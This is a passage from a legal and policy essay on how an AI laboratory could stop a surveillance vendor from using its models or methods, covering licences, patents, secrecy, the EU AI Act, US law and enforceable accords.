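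Leal postponed the trial planned for January because another case had overrun. Another law firm, Baker Botts, reports a February 2026 ruling on whether consumers can sue, but the case continued. By June the court had listed the trial for 10 to 19 August, according to Torque News. Spider's Web's *Ten spór może zmienić przyszłość TV. "Trzęsienie ziemi"* (2026) put the wait for a judgment at three to six months, which would mean a decision between November 2026 and February 2027.

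A victory for the Conservancy would mainly help product recipients who want something the licence promises them. The people the surveillance vendor tracks are not its customers, and a court might well consider them incidental beneficiaries of a surveillance ban. A laboratory could improve their position by stating in its licence that anyone harmed by a forbidden use may sue. They would still need a defendant that had accepted the licence, so they could perhaps sue a vendor that downloaded the model from the laboratory but not one that got it from the start-up.

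### The open-source objection

Many programmers oppose use limits even when courts would enforce them. The Open Source Definition, which the Open Source Initiative uses to approve licences, forbids licences from restricting use in any field. OpenRAIL and Llama licences therefore do not qualify as open source, though people often call the models open source.

The rule is meant to spare programmers from checking a separate list of forbidden uses for each component, since they may combine hundreds from different authors. Authors can also draft restrictions badly. Henderson and Lemley point out that a general ban on medical uses could do more harm than good, and that Llama 3.2's ban on circumventing safety measures has no exception for researchers testing them. A loosely worded surveillance ban might also stop a human rights group from analysing thousands of police messages to document abuses.

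Supporters of use limits can answer that a licence establishes what responsible users should do, even if no court would enforce it. Henderson and Lemley offer some evidence for this, citing research showing that people feel they should keep contracts even when the law would not make them. They add that machine learning researchers take model terms seriously, and that one reportedly left Google because the company had trained a model on ChatGPT's outputs. Companies may also obey doubtful terms because a lawsuit would be expensive.

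But a licence can influence only people who see it, and the studies of Hugging Face and GitHub suggest that many users of restricted models never do. Among those who do, a hospital software company might give up a minor surveillance feature to avoid a dispute with the laboratory. The vendor would have to give up its whole business to comply, and it can instead use one of the many models released under Apache 2.0.

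## Published papers and methods

In route (d), the surveillance vendor reads one of the laboratory's papers and writes its own code. The vendor has not accepted a licence and does not have an account that the laboratory could close. The laboratory owns the copyright in the paper, but copyright does not cover the method it describes.

### Why anyone may use a published method

US copyright law protects the way an author expresses an idea, but not the idea itself. The rule comes from *Baker v. Selden* (1879). Selden had written a book explaining his bookkeeping system, and Baker sold account books that used a similar one. The Supreme Court held that Selden's copyright covered his explanation, but that only a patent could have stopped others from using the system. "The object of the one is explanation; the object of the other is use," the Court wrote, in a passage reprinted in CALI's *Limitations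 on Copyrightability*. Congress later put the rule into the Copyright Act. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Ideas, Methods, or Systems* lists formulas and algorithms among the things copyright does not protect. English and EU law make much the same distinction.

The vendor would therefore need permission to reprint the paper or copy any code that came with it, but not to read the equations and write its own code from them.

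The transformer, the design behind most large language models, shows how much a developer can give away by publishing its methods. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) described a network that processes all the words in a passage together and calculates how much each should affect the interpretation of the others. It was faster to train than earlier systems, which mostly worked through the words in order, and it beat the best existing results in English-to-German translation. Most of the authors worked at Google, but OpenAI used the transformer the following year in its first GPT model and later in ChatGPT, which competes with Google's products.

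A notice on the online version of *Attention Is All You Need* allows people to reproduce its tables and figures only in journalistic or scholarly works. Copyright protects the diagrams, so Google can restrict copying them, but a competitor can build the network without reproducing any. Google ruled out weapons and some kinds of surveillance in its 2018 principles, but people who had learned the method from the paper had no duty to follow those principles.

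### What a patent adds

A patent is the main exception. Its owner can stop others from making, using or selling an invention, including people who have never dealt with the owner and people who came up with the invention independently. To get a patent, the applicant has to show that the invention is new, useful and not obvious. A laboratory that publishes before applying can lose the right to a patent, immediately in most of Europe and after a year in the United States.

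Google filed its first patent application on the transformer on 23 May 2017, about three weeks before *Attention Is All You Need* appeared. The paper's eight authors are the inventors on one of the resulting patents, *Attention-Based Sequence Transduction Neural Networks* (Shazeer, Gomez and colleagues, 2020), which should last until May 2038 if Google pays the fees. A system infringes a patent only if it has every element of at least one claim, so some later designs may not infringe this one. Still, Google could have tried to license the transformer for translation and medicine while refusing surveillance firms.

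Google is not known to have done so, and *Who owns artificial intelligence?* (Calvin and Leung, 2020) helps explain why. Large technology companies collect patents mainly to deter lawsuits, since anyone who sues them risks being sued in return. A Google patent lawyer called this "mutually assured destruction". These companies also publish their research freely because good researchers want to work where they can publish.

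OpenAI's *Our approach to patents* (2025) is a pledge to use the company's patents only defensively. One exception covers people who "engage in activities that harm us or our users", but it does not mention harm to humanity, the concern of OpenAI's Charter. Some of the people the vendor tracks probably use ChatGPT, so OpenAI might argue that the exception applies, but it would still be free not to sue. Crouch (2024) thought the pledge so ambiguous that it might be more a publicity move than a meaningful commitment. Courts have given little guidance on interpreting such promises. According to *OpenAI's patent pledge*, the English High Court was the first to analyse one, in a dispute between the vaccine makers Moderna, Pfizer and BioNTech.

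### The Broad Institute's CRISPR licences

The Broad Institute, a research centre founded by MIT and Harvard, has used patents to do what the laboratory in the example would like to do. It owns important patents on CRISPR, a tool for editing the DNA of living cells. In September 2016 it announced that the seed company Monsanto could use them in agriculture, with three exceptions. Rozen, in *Licensing CRISPR for Agriculture*, gave the Broad's reasons:

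- **Gene drives**, which spread an altered gene quickly through a wild species, could disrupt ecosystems.
- **Sterile seeds** could force farmers to buy new seed every year. The ban does not cover plants that are naturally sterile.
- **Tobacco** causes disease. Licensees may still edit tobacco plants for basic research, or to manufacture other products such as medical proteins.

These terms are much more precise than a promise to avoid harm, and the exceptions allow useful work that a blanket ban would have stopped. The Broad had also restricted an earlier licence for human medicine. Guerrini, Curnutte and colleagues (2017) report in *The rise of the ethical license* that Editas Medicine agreed not to modify human embryos or germ cells (eggs and sperm) or edit animal cells to create organs for transplant into people.

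The restrictions bind companies because each one needs a licence and must accept the terms to get it. The Broad Institute has extended them to patents it doesn't control. Seed companies also needed rights held by Pioneer, another seed company, so the Broad and Pioneer began to offer a joint licence. The Broad's *Removing a major CRISPR licensing roadblock in agriculture* explains that this licence includes the Broad's three bans.

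The Broad has to enforce the bans itself. Scheinerman and Sherkow (2021) point out in *Governance Choices of Genome Editing Patents* that patent owners must find infringers and sue them. A farmer harmed by sterile seeds could not bring the patent claim in the Broad's place. It is hard to tell how much difference the bans have made. Rozen noted that nobody had ever sold sterile seeds commercially, so Monsanto probably gave up little by making that promise, at least.

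### Where a patent's control ends

Under the doctrine of patent exhaustion, a patent owner loses its patent rights over an object once it sells that object. Lexmark sold discounted printer cartridges to customers who agreed to use them only once, and Impression Products refilled and resold them. In 2017 the US Supreme Court held that Lexmark could not sue for patent infringement, even though the company knew about the restriction when it resold the cartridges. At most, Lexmark could sue its own customers for breach of contract.

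The same thing happens when a licensee makes a sale that its licence allows. If the laboratory's partner sells a hospital a computer with a patented system installed, and the hospital resells it to the surveillance vendor, the laboratory has no patent claim over that machine. The vendor still could not make more copies of the system. In *Bowman v. Monsanto* (2013), the Court held that a farmer who had bought patented soybeans could not grow new generations of them without permission.

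A patent holder can still enforce its patent after a sale that the licence does not allow. In 1938 the Supreme Court held that a manufacturer licensed to make amplifiers for home use infringed by knowingly selling some for use in cinemas, and that the buyer, which knew about the limit, also infringed. The laboratory should therefore restrict which customers its partner may sell to, rather than rely on conditions that buyers are supposed to follow after the sale.

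A patent expires 20 years after filing. Guerrini and colleagues consider this an advantage because it gives lawmakers time to decide on permanent rules.

An American patent applies only in the United States. In 2018 the scientist He Jiankui announced in China that he had edited the genes of twin girls as embryos, and a Chinese court later sent him to prison. The Broad's licences forbid such work, but a scientist prepared to ignore ethical guidelines is unlikely to ask for a licence. OpenAI would face a similar territorial limit, at least on its early filings. IPKat's *OpenAI's large language model (LLM) patents* (2024) found that all of OpenAI's published applications were American.

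**Alternatives.** Older gene-editing tools exist, and a rival group led by the University of California has claimed CRISPR patents. In 2017, the US patent office's appeal board decided that the Broad's claims on editing plant and animal cells covered a different invention from the rival group's. Sherkow (2025) explains in *A Bare Hope of a Result* that this decision left the Broad free to sell lucrative licences. If the Broad had lost those patents, companies would no longer have needed its permission or had to accept its bans. The dispute has continued since 2017.

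Under a federal statute, the US government can use any patented invention without the owner's permission, and the owner can claim only reasonable payment. Calvin and Leung give surveillance as an example of a use that an owner could not prevent. The statute also protects contractors working with the government's authorisation, so a vendor building a system for a federal agency could use a laboratory's patented invention without the laboratory's permission.

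### Would ethical licensing suit AI methods?

Guerrini and colleagues recommend the Broad's approach, which they call ethical licensing, for other controversial biotechnologies. A patent owner can act without waiting for a political consensus, often understands the dangers early, and can go to court. They acknowledge that restrictions make a licence less valuable, and that an owner may not want the responsibility of deciding what is ethical.

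Critics mainly object to leaving that decision to a private owner. Scheinerman and Sherkow call such arrangements antidemocratic in many ways, because the public has no say in what the owner forbids, and warn that owners could quickly reverse their restrictions. Feeney, Cockbain and Sterckx (2021), in *Ethics, Patents and Genome Editing*, support ethical licensing where its aims are good, but note that an owner could equally use it for bad ones. They also worry that it might make legislation seem less urgent. Ebrahim (2025), in *Bioethics of Patents Licensing*, argues that licences could follow public values more closely, for example in countries with religious bodies of law. That might answer the objection in a society that largely agrees on its values, but AI developers sell to many societies without such agreement.

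Patents on AI methods also raise practical difficulties. A company that edits a crop has to grow and sell it, and often has to deal with a regulator, so a patent owner has a reasonable chance of noticing. But the vendor can run a patented training method on its own servers, and the laboratory may never find out. Programmers can often replace one technique with another that works nearly as well. American courts also refuse patents on abstract ideas, which rules out some purely mathematical methods. Calvin and Leung reported that examiners initially rejected more than 90 per cent of AI-related applications in the years before 2020, but the obstacle is smaller than this suggests, because examiners initially reject most applications in every field and applicants then amend them.

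A laboratory that wins its case may still be unable to stop the surveillance. Since 2006, US courts have not automatically ordered infringers to stop. They may instead let the vendor pay the laboratory a royalty and continue the use that the laboratory had pledged to prevent.

Calvin and Leung suggest that developers could pool their patents and license them only to companies that accept shared ethical standards. Pooling would make it harder for companies to switch to another method, though competition authorities might object if rivals jointly refused to deal with a customer. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, has proposed the more modest step of enforcing gene drive patents against researchers who don't disclose their plans and safety precautions. An AI laboratory could similarly license a method on condition that users publish what they build with it, which a surveillance firm might find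 harder to accept than a royalty.

Ethical licensing probably suits a narrow invention best, such as a new way to recognise people by their walk, if the laboratory can detect its use in a finished product. It is a poor fit for a general training method. A laboratory that wanted to use patents this way would also have to start suing people in a field where most large companies have avoided doing so.

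### GPT-2 and the limits of delay

The laboratory could instead keep its method to itself. OpenAI wrote in its Charter that it expected safety concerns to make it publish less, and it tried a limited version of this in 2019. On 14 February it published a paper about GPT-2, a model that could continue almost any piece of text, but released only a small version with 124 million parameters. It withheld the full 1.5-billion-parameter model because it feared people would use it to produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November. In the meantime, OpenAI studied possible misuse and gave four research organisations early access under legal agreements.

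Other people had already begun to copy GPT-2. In June a student in Munich, Connor Leahy, announced that he had trained his own version, but after talking to OpenAI and others he decided not to release it. In August two computer scientists from Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released a model the same size as the full GPT-2. They had spent about $50,000 on cloud computing and rebuilt the training data from OpenAI's description.

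Leahy's decision shows that a developer can sometimes persuade an outsider who has no obligation to it. But OpenAI needed everyone with the skill and money to agree, so one refusal ended its control. The delay gained about six months. In November OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, which might mean that the delay had helped or that the model had never been very dangerous.

### What laboratories withhold now

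OpenAI withheld GPT-2's weights but published the method. In March 2023 it withheld much more about GPT-4, including the model's size, training data and training method, citing both competition and safety. Leading American developers now usually release a new model with a "system card", which reports tests of its abilities and safeguards but does not explain how to rebuild the model. They still publish much of their safety research. In 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on strategically important papers about generative AI. Some Chinese developers, notably DeepSeek, have continued to publish weights and detailed accounts of their training.

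Withholding a method gives a laboratory more legal control than publishing it. The laboratory can require a confidentiality agreement from anyone it tells, and trade secret law lets it sue someone who steals the method or knowingly buys it from a thief. The law does not stop others from discovering the method themselves, and employees take general knowledge with them when they change jobs.

Secrecy is also the easiest part of a charter to keep, because it protects profits as well as the public. Outsiders usually cannot tell which purpose a developer had in mind, and secrecy makes its other claims harder to check. After OpenAI released GPT-2, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed that the model had memorised hundreds of passages from its training data, some containing people's names and contact details. They could run the model as often as they liked and ask OpenAI to confirm what was in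 the data. A developer can give selected researchers similar access without publishing the model, but it then decides who can examine it.

OpenAI also said in its Charter that it expected sharing safety research to become more important, but safety research is hard to separate from other AI research. In 2017 Paul Christiano of OpenAI and colleagues there and at DeepMind published a way to train AI systems on people's judgements of their behaviour. They meant it partly as safety research, but developers later used it to turn raw language models into commercial chatbots. If the researchers had kept it secret, other laboratories would have lacked a useful way to make models follow instructions and refuse harmful requests.

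A laboratory that wants to hinder the surveillance vendor should therefore withhold as little as it can. It might publish a general method for analysing video and a test for detecting misuse, but withhold the details that make the method good at following one person from camera to camera. Hospitals and the vendor could both still use the general method, but the vendor would have to work out the tracking itself.

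## Laws that place duties directly on downstream users

A legislature can forbid a vendor's surveillance even if the vendor wrote its own code from a published paper and never dealt with the laboratory. A statute can bind the vendor without a contract with the laboratory, notice of its charter, or copyright in the model weights. Its effect depends on whether it covers what the vendor does and whether anyone enforces it.

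The European Union has gone furthest in regulating the whole AI supply chain. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, assigns duties by role. A "provider" develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A "deployer" uses a system for anything other than private purposes. Companies outside the EU have these duties too if they sell there or if someone uses their system's output there. The heaviest duties concern "high-risk" systems, such as those for recruitment, credit scoring, recognising people at a distance and some police work.

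The EU amended the Act in 2026 through a law called the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Its main effect was to postpone the high-risk duties, most of which would have applied from August 2026. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the amended text, which gives these dates and maximum fines:

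| Rule | Who must comply | Applies from | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices (Article 5) | Sellers and users, depending on the practice | 2 February 2025; two new bans from 2 December 2026 | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover |
| Information about general-purpose models (Article 53) | The model's provider | 2 August 2025; fines from 2 August 2026 | €15 million or 3% |
| Duties of a high-risk system's provider, including anyone who takes over that role (Articles 16 and 25) | The provider | 2 December 2027 | €15 million or 3% |
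| Duties of a high-risk system's users (Article 26) | The deployer | 2 December 2027 | €15 million or 3% |

The limit is normally the higher of the two figures, but it is the lower one for small companies that break the rules on systems. The duties for high-risk AI in products such as lifts and medical devices start on 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market when the high-risk duties begin are exempt until someone significantly changes their design, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. The surveillance vendor therefore has a reason to sell its current version to police forces before December 2027.

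### What the model's provider must pass on

Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose model to give companies that build on the model enough information to understand it and meet their own obligations. This information must include the model's licence and "the acceptable use policies applicable". A provider that releases its model openly under a free licence is exempt, unless the model poses "systemic risk". The Act presumes such a risk when training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps).

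A vendor that built on the laboratory's hosted model would thus receive the surveillance ban in writing, but Article 53 does not require the vendor to obey it. This written notice could still help the laboratory in a contract dispute, since Chae and colleagues list lack of notice among the reasons usage policies seldom bind users. The laboratory would also have to show that the vendor had agreed to the ban.

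### When a downstream company becomes a provider

Article 25 stops companies from avoiding a provider's duties by buying a system and altering it. A company takes on those duties if it does any of the following:

- puts its own name on a high-risk system that is already on the market
- substantially modifies such a system, and the system remains high-risk
- changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk

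For example, a consultancy might take a general-purpose chatbot and sell it to employers for ranking job applicants. The consultancy would have to manage the risks, write the technical documentation and have the system assessed before selling it. The chatbot's original provider would no longer count as the provider of that version, but would have to help the consultancy comply. The Omnibus specified that this help includes documentation, information about known failures and access for testing, and introduced a fine for refusing to provide it.

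The surveillance vendor is already a provider because it sells a system under its own name, so Article 25 isn't needed to make it one. It would have a provider's duties for any high-risk version, whether it built that version from the laboratory's weights or from scratch.

### How much modification makes a new model

Article 25 deals with systems, and the Act does not specify when someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new model. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), this happens only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats the use of more than a third of the original model's training computation as an indication of such a change.

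If the laboratory used 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train its model, a modifier would become a provider only by using more than a third of that, or 10²⁵ operations, to modify it.

The start-up that trained the laboratory's model further to summarise chat messages would fall far below this threshold. Training computation is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of data. Fine-tuning usually leaves the number of parameters about the same, so the start-up can compare amounts of data. If the laboratory trained on 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), the start-up would need about 5 trillion to reach the threshold. Fine-tuning on 100 million tokens, about as much text as 1,000 books, would take about 2 × 10²⁰ operations, or 1/50,000 of the threshold.

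A modifier may not know how much computation the original took and may be unable to estimate it. The Commission then substitutes a fixed threshold:

| What the modifier knows | Threshold |
|---|---|
| The original took 3 × 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁵ |
| Only that the original has systemic risk | A third of 10²⁵, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Only that the original is a general-purpose model without systemic risk | A third of 10²³, or about 3.3 × 10²² |

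A company that used 5 × 10²⁴ operations for a modification would stay below the threshold if it knew the laboratory's true figure, but would become a provider if the laboratory kept that figure secret. The start-up would be far below all three thresholds.

A modifier that becomes a provider must document only its own changes and the data it added. But if the original model had systemic risk, the modifier must also notify the Commission and meet the extra duties for such models, including testing them and reporting serious incidents.

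The Commission accepts that few modifications may currently meet the test, which it describes as mainly forward-looking. In its *General FAQ*, it says that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances". This spares thousands of small companies from paperwork, but computation is a poor measure of danger because users can remove a model's safeguards with very little training. The one-third figure is only an indication, so the Commission could still argue that removing safeguards had significantly increased the systemic risk, though its FAQ would make that argument harder.

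The guidelines do not bind the courts, and the Commission has said that it may change its approach, though it does not appear to have done so yet. Mayer Brown (2026) dates guidelines on general-purpose AI to 18 July 2026, but this is probably a mistake, because the European Commission's page for the guidelines (2025) gives the date as 18 July 2025. The Omnibus did not write the one-third rule into the Act.

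### Duties of deployers and uses forbidden to everyone

From December 2027, an organisation that uses a high-risk system must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system and keep the system's logs for at least six months. If the organisation has reason to think that the system endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must stop using the system and inform the provider and the authorities. Public bodies must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before first using most high-risk systems.

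The Act has stricter rules for police who search recorded footage for a face. They must request permission within 48 hours from a judge, or from an administrative authority whose binding decisions a court can review. They don't need permission for the first identification of a possible suspect based on objective facts linked to the offence. The Act bans untargeted searches that have no link to a crime, a threat of crime or a missing person. This is close to a ban on mass surveillance, but it covers only biometric identification by law enforcement.

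Article 5 of the EU AI Act prohibits some practices outright. Nobody may sell or use a system that builds a facial recognition database by indiscriminately scraping images from the internet or security cameras. The article also bans selling or using systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime solely from their profile or personality, and systems that infer individuals' political opinions or religion from biometric data.

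The ban on live facial recognition in public places is narrower, covering only use for law enforcement, with exceptions for finding certain victims and missing people, preventing serious threats, and locating suspects in serious crimes. National law must permit the exception, and a judge or independent authority must normally approve each use beforehand. Article 5 does not prohibit selling such a system, so a vendor could lawfully supply one to a police force that would break the law by using it on every passer-by.

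One of the two bans that the Omnibus added covers realistic sexual images of identifiable people made without their consent. Developers had done little to enforce their licences against people who used Stable Diffusion to make such images. Under the new ban, a regulator need not show that a company accepted a licence before acting against it for using a system this way. The regulator can also act against a seller whose system foreseeably produces such images and lacks reasonable safeguards. The Act does not place deployers' duties on individuals who use AI privately, so other laws must cover them.

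### Whether a developer's own bans gain force

The Act could give some legal effect to a developer's list of forbidden uses through a system's "intended purpose", which helps determine whether the system is high-risk. The provider defines that purpose in its instructions, sales materials and technical documents. In May 2026 the Commission published draft guidelines on interpreting these materials. According to Slaughter and May's *Guidelines on how to comply with high-risk AI finally published*, usage policies and terms of service also count.

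However, a provider cannot avoid the high-risk category just by adding a ban on high-risk uses to its terms. If it presents a system as broadly useful and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat those uses as intended. DLA Piper (2026) calls this effectively a presumption against providers of multi-purpose systems, and Wilson Sonsini's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026) warns that generic contractual exclusions won't work. The Commission's guidelines will not be binding even when final, and SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Commission had no formal timetable for adopting them.

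This gives a developer a reason to act consistently with its charter. If the developer published a pledge against surveillance while its sales staff pitched a chatbot to police forces for profiling suspects, the pledge would probably not keep the chatbot out of the high-risk category. But the penalty for inconsistency would fall on the developer, while the customer's duties would depend on what the customer did.

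Even a clear and consistent exclusion does not make the excluded use illegal. A customer that repurposes the chatbot to profile suspects becomes the provider under Article 25 and may continue if it meets a provider's requirements. Because the laboratory clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one, it would not have to supply documentation or other help. Without that help, the customer might find compliance difficult, so the ban would have some practical force.

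Article 26 could also allow regulators to enforce a laboratory's own restrictions. Suppose the laboratory itself sells a high-risk system for finding missing children and states in the instructions that police must not use it on demonstrators. Article 26 requires deployers to follow a system's instructions, so a police force that ignored the ban would arguably break the Act as well as its contract, and a regulator could intervene without the laboratory's help. No court has yet considered this argument, and a court might decide that instructions cover only safe operation. Each member state also decides how far its public bodies can be fined. The argument would not work against the surveillance vendor's customers, because the vendor writes the instructions for its own system.

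Finally, the Act requires the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of its model to agree in writing on information and technical access. Open-source components are exempt unless they are general-purpose models, so on its face the rule covers even a laboratory that only posts such a model's weights for download, though it is hard to see how the laboratory could sign an agreement with every stranger who builds a high-risk system from them. A laboratory negotiating with a known customer could insist on adding its surveillance ban, but the Act does not require the customer to accept it. The European Office of Cyprus' *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists forthcoming guidance on responsibilities along the AI value chain, which may clarify how the rule works.

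### American law

The United States has no federal equivalent of the AI Act, but older laws still apply to people who use AI. Under the federal Wiretap Act, intercepting private communications is a crime unless an exception applies, such as a court order or a participant's consent. A vendor who secretly collected people's messages in transit could go to prison, whichever model they used to summarise them. Summarising public posts would not be an offence under that Act.

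Privacy law varies by state. In Illinois, a company generally needs a person's written consent before collecting a scan of their face, and people can sue for damages without proving financial loss. The American Civil Liberties Union and others sued Clearview AI under this law for building a facial recognition database from billions of online photographs. In a 2022 settlement, Clearview agreed to stop selling access to the database to most private companies nationwide. But the law does not apply to contractors working for Illinois's state and local government, so it would not protect residents from the vendor's work for their own police.

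Federal regulators can also act against a deployer. In 2023 the FTC accused the pharmacy chain Rite Aid of using facial recognition that wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters, and the company agreed not to use the technology for surveillance for five years. The FTC relied on its power over unfair practices, so it did not have to show that Rite Aid had broken a promise.

Product liability law no longer requires privity, a direct contract between the injured person and the manufacturer. In 1916 New York's highest court let Donald MacPherson sue Buick after a wheel on his car collapsed, although he had bought the car from a dealer. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother to bring similar claims against Character.AI, a chatbot company, over her son's suicide. But product liability mainly covers physical injury and property damage. People whose movements the vendor records have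 usually suffered neither, and the vendor's system has no defect if it tracks them as its designers intended.

States have started to regulate deployers of AI specifically, but mostly in other areas. Colorado passed a broad law in 2024 on discrimination in decisions such as those about jobs, housing and loans, then postponed it before it took effect. Since January 2026, Illinois has required employers to tell workers when they use AI in certain employment decisions. A Texas law that took effect the same month forbids anyone to deploy AI with the intent to encourage self-harm or unlawfully discriminate. It also bars government bodies from using AI to identify people from biometric data or images gathered from public sources without their consent, but only if the gathering would violate those people's existing legal rights. California's SB 53 covers only developers.

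### Export controls

American export controls can bind later buyers of goods, which private restrictions seldom do. The US Commerce Department requires a licence to send many American products, software and technical data to certain countries and organisations, and the requirement can still apply when a foreign company resells them. In October 2019 the department restricted exports to Hikvision, SenseTime, Megvii and other Chinese companies, citing their role in the repression of Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities. A distributor in a third country that knowingly passed controlled American software to one of these companies without a licence would break American law even if it had signed no agreement restricting resale.

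US export controls generally don't cover published information, so a restricted company can still read a paper or download openly released weights. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule to control exports of the most powerful closed models' weights. That May, the Trump administration announced that it would repeal the rule and not enforce it in the meantime. Under EU controls, authorities can require a licence to export surveillance technology that a buyer may use for internal repression.

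### The surveillance vendor and its customers

The vendor's legal position depends heavily on who buys its system.

| Customer | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Police force | Live facial recognition in public is mostly illegal; untargeted searches of recorded faces will be from December 2027. Profiling suspects is high-risk but permitted | The Constitution limits searches by the police. The vendor is mostly free to sell unless it illegally intercepts messages or breaks a state law |
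| Intelligence agency | The AI Act does not apply if the use is exclusively for national security | The Wiretap Act allows surveillance authorised under foreign intelligence law |
| Foreign government | The AI Act generally does not cover a system sold and used entirely abroad, but the vendor may need an export licence | The vendor may need an export licence, depending on the product and the buyer |
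| Private company | Data protection law usually requires a legal basis for tracking people | The answer varies by state |

The EU AI Act's national security exemption depends on a system's purpose, "regardless of the type of entity" involved, so a private contractor can benefit from it. The exemption covers only systems used "exclusively" for exempt purposes. If a vendor sold the same system to an intelligence agency and a police force, the Act would still cover the police version. National constitutions and the European Convention on Human Rights would still restrict the intelligence agency.

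England has no equivalent of the AI Act, but human rights and data protection law also limit the police there. In 2020 the Court of Appeal held that South Wales Police had used live facial recognition unlawfully, partly because the force's rules left officers too much discretion over whom to look for and where. The judges did not ban the technology, and police forces still use it under revised rules. A 2016 statute expressly permits intelligence agencies to intercept communications in bulk, mainly those of people abroad, if a minister issues a warrant and a senior judge approves it.

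Enforcement is harder when the vendor has no office or assets where its victims live. Data protection authorities in France, Italy, Greece and the Netherlands fined Clearview about €90 million in total, but the company argued that European law did not apply to it. A regulator can more easily punish a local police force that buys such a service than the foreign company that sells it.

### What the legislature leaves out

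These laws cover only the harms the legislature chose to include, which may leave out some that a charter forbids. OpenAI promised in its Charter to avoid enabling uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power", but the AI Act has no general prohibition on such uses. Article 5 of the Act also does not prohibit tracking everyone's phone across a city, because a phone's location is not biometric data. Data protection law may make this tracking illegal for a private company, but it is much less clear that it does so for a state agency with statutory powers.

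In some cases, the law authorises what the laboratory promised to prevent. An English intelligence agency with a bulk interception warrant may lawfully collect the messages of people it does not suspect of anything. Many people would call that mass surveillance, and the laboratory might reasonably refuse to support it. But Parliament authorised it after a public debate, which gives it a democratic authority that the laboratory's pledge lacks. If the vendor learned its method from a published paper and sold its system only to that agency, it could lawfully act against the laboratory's pledge every day.

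## Proposals for obligations that someone can enforce

Where no statute forbids the vendor's work, the laboratory has to create an enforceable obligation itself or persuade a legislature to create one. Any proposal for doing so has to answer seven questions:

1. Who owes the duty?
2. To whom do they owe it?
3. What counts as a breach?
4. Who can detect a breach?
5. Who can sue?
6. What can a court order?
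7. Does the duty survive if someone passes on the technology, amends the document or sells the company?

A charter answers little beyond the first question, and its general wording makes the third especially hard to answer. A Carnegie Endowment primer describes a more precise kind of promise, the "if-then commitment". A developer commits in advance to having certain safeguards in place if a model has a certain capability, and to delaying the model if they are not. The primer's main example is a model that could guide a novice through making a chemical or biological weapon. Companies can try out such commitments voluntarily, and regulators could later enforce them.

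For surveillance, the trigger would have to be a use of the system. A contract might say that if a customer's system follows identifiable people from camera to camera without their consent or a warrant naming them, the supplier must suspend the account within seven days. A judge could decide whether that had happened. But a forbidden use happens on somebody else's premises, unlike a capability test, which a developer can run in its own laboratory, so a precise definition doesn't answer the fourth question.

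### The White House accord of 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

The accord fits on one page, and The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes most of its commitments. Each company promises "robust internal controls" to monitor its models in areas such as cybersecurity and biological threats, and to stop them hacking into other systems. An internal team and an independent external auditor or evaluator will each check that the controls work. A board committee will receive the reports and make sure any problems are fixed.

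These commitments are more specific than those in most charters. An outsider could at least find out whether a company has an auditor and a board committee. But "robust" is undefined, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord doesn't create a common, government-appointed auditor or specify a single testing method. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that it has no formal enforcement mechanism. The signatories wrote that it may make sense to turn the steps into law "over time".

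Under the accord, companies should earn their customers' trust, but customers face no restrictions on what they may do. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that the accord purports to represent companies "training and deploying frontier models", and that far more companies deploy models than train them. The word "and" suggests only companies that do both. The surveillance vendor has not signed the accord, whichever reading is correct.

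### An outside body with the right to sue

An older accord gave unions the power to enforce it. In 2013 the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. More than 200 clothing companies then signed a contract with two international union federations. The companies agreed to make their suppliers accept inspections and repairs, and to stop buying from any that refused. In 2016 the unions brought arbitration claims against two companies, alleging they had failed to get factories repaired on time. Both settled, and one paid $2.3 million, mostly for repairs.

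| Question | Bangladesh accord (2013) | White House accord (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Who owes the duty? | Clothing companies that signed | Six AI companies |
| To whom? | The unions that signed | Nobody in particular |
| What is a breach? | Failing to make a supplier carry out listed repairs by a deadline | Lacking controls, a checking team, an auditor or a board committee |
| Who can detect it? | Independent engineers, who published their reports | Internal teams and an outside auditor |
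| Who can sue? | The unions, through arbitration | Nobody, under the accord itself |
| What is the remedy? | An award that courts can enforce | None |
| Does it last? | Five years, followed by new agreements | No fixed term |

A laboratory could copy the Bangladesh arrangement by giving a named human rights group the right, in each customer's contract, to enforce the ban on mass surveillance. Courts tend to treat members of the public as incidental beneficiaries, who cannot enforce a contract, but naming the group would leave little doubt that the parties meant it to have that right. The group would also have less reason than the laboratory to overlook a breach by a lucrative customer.

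Under American and English law, the parties to a contract can often change or cancel an outsider's rights until the outsider has accepted or relied on them. The contract should therefore require the group's written consent to any change. It should also bind any company that buys the customer's business and takes over the contract.

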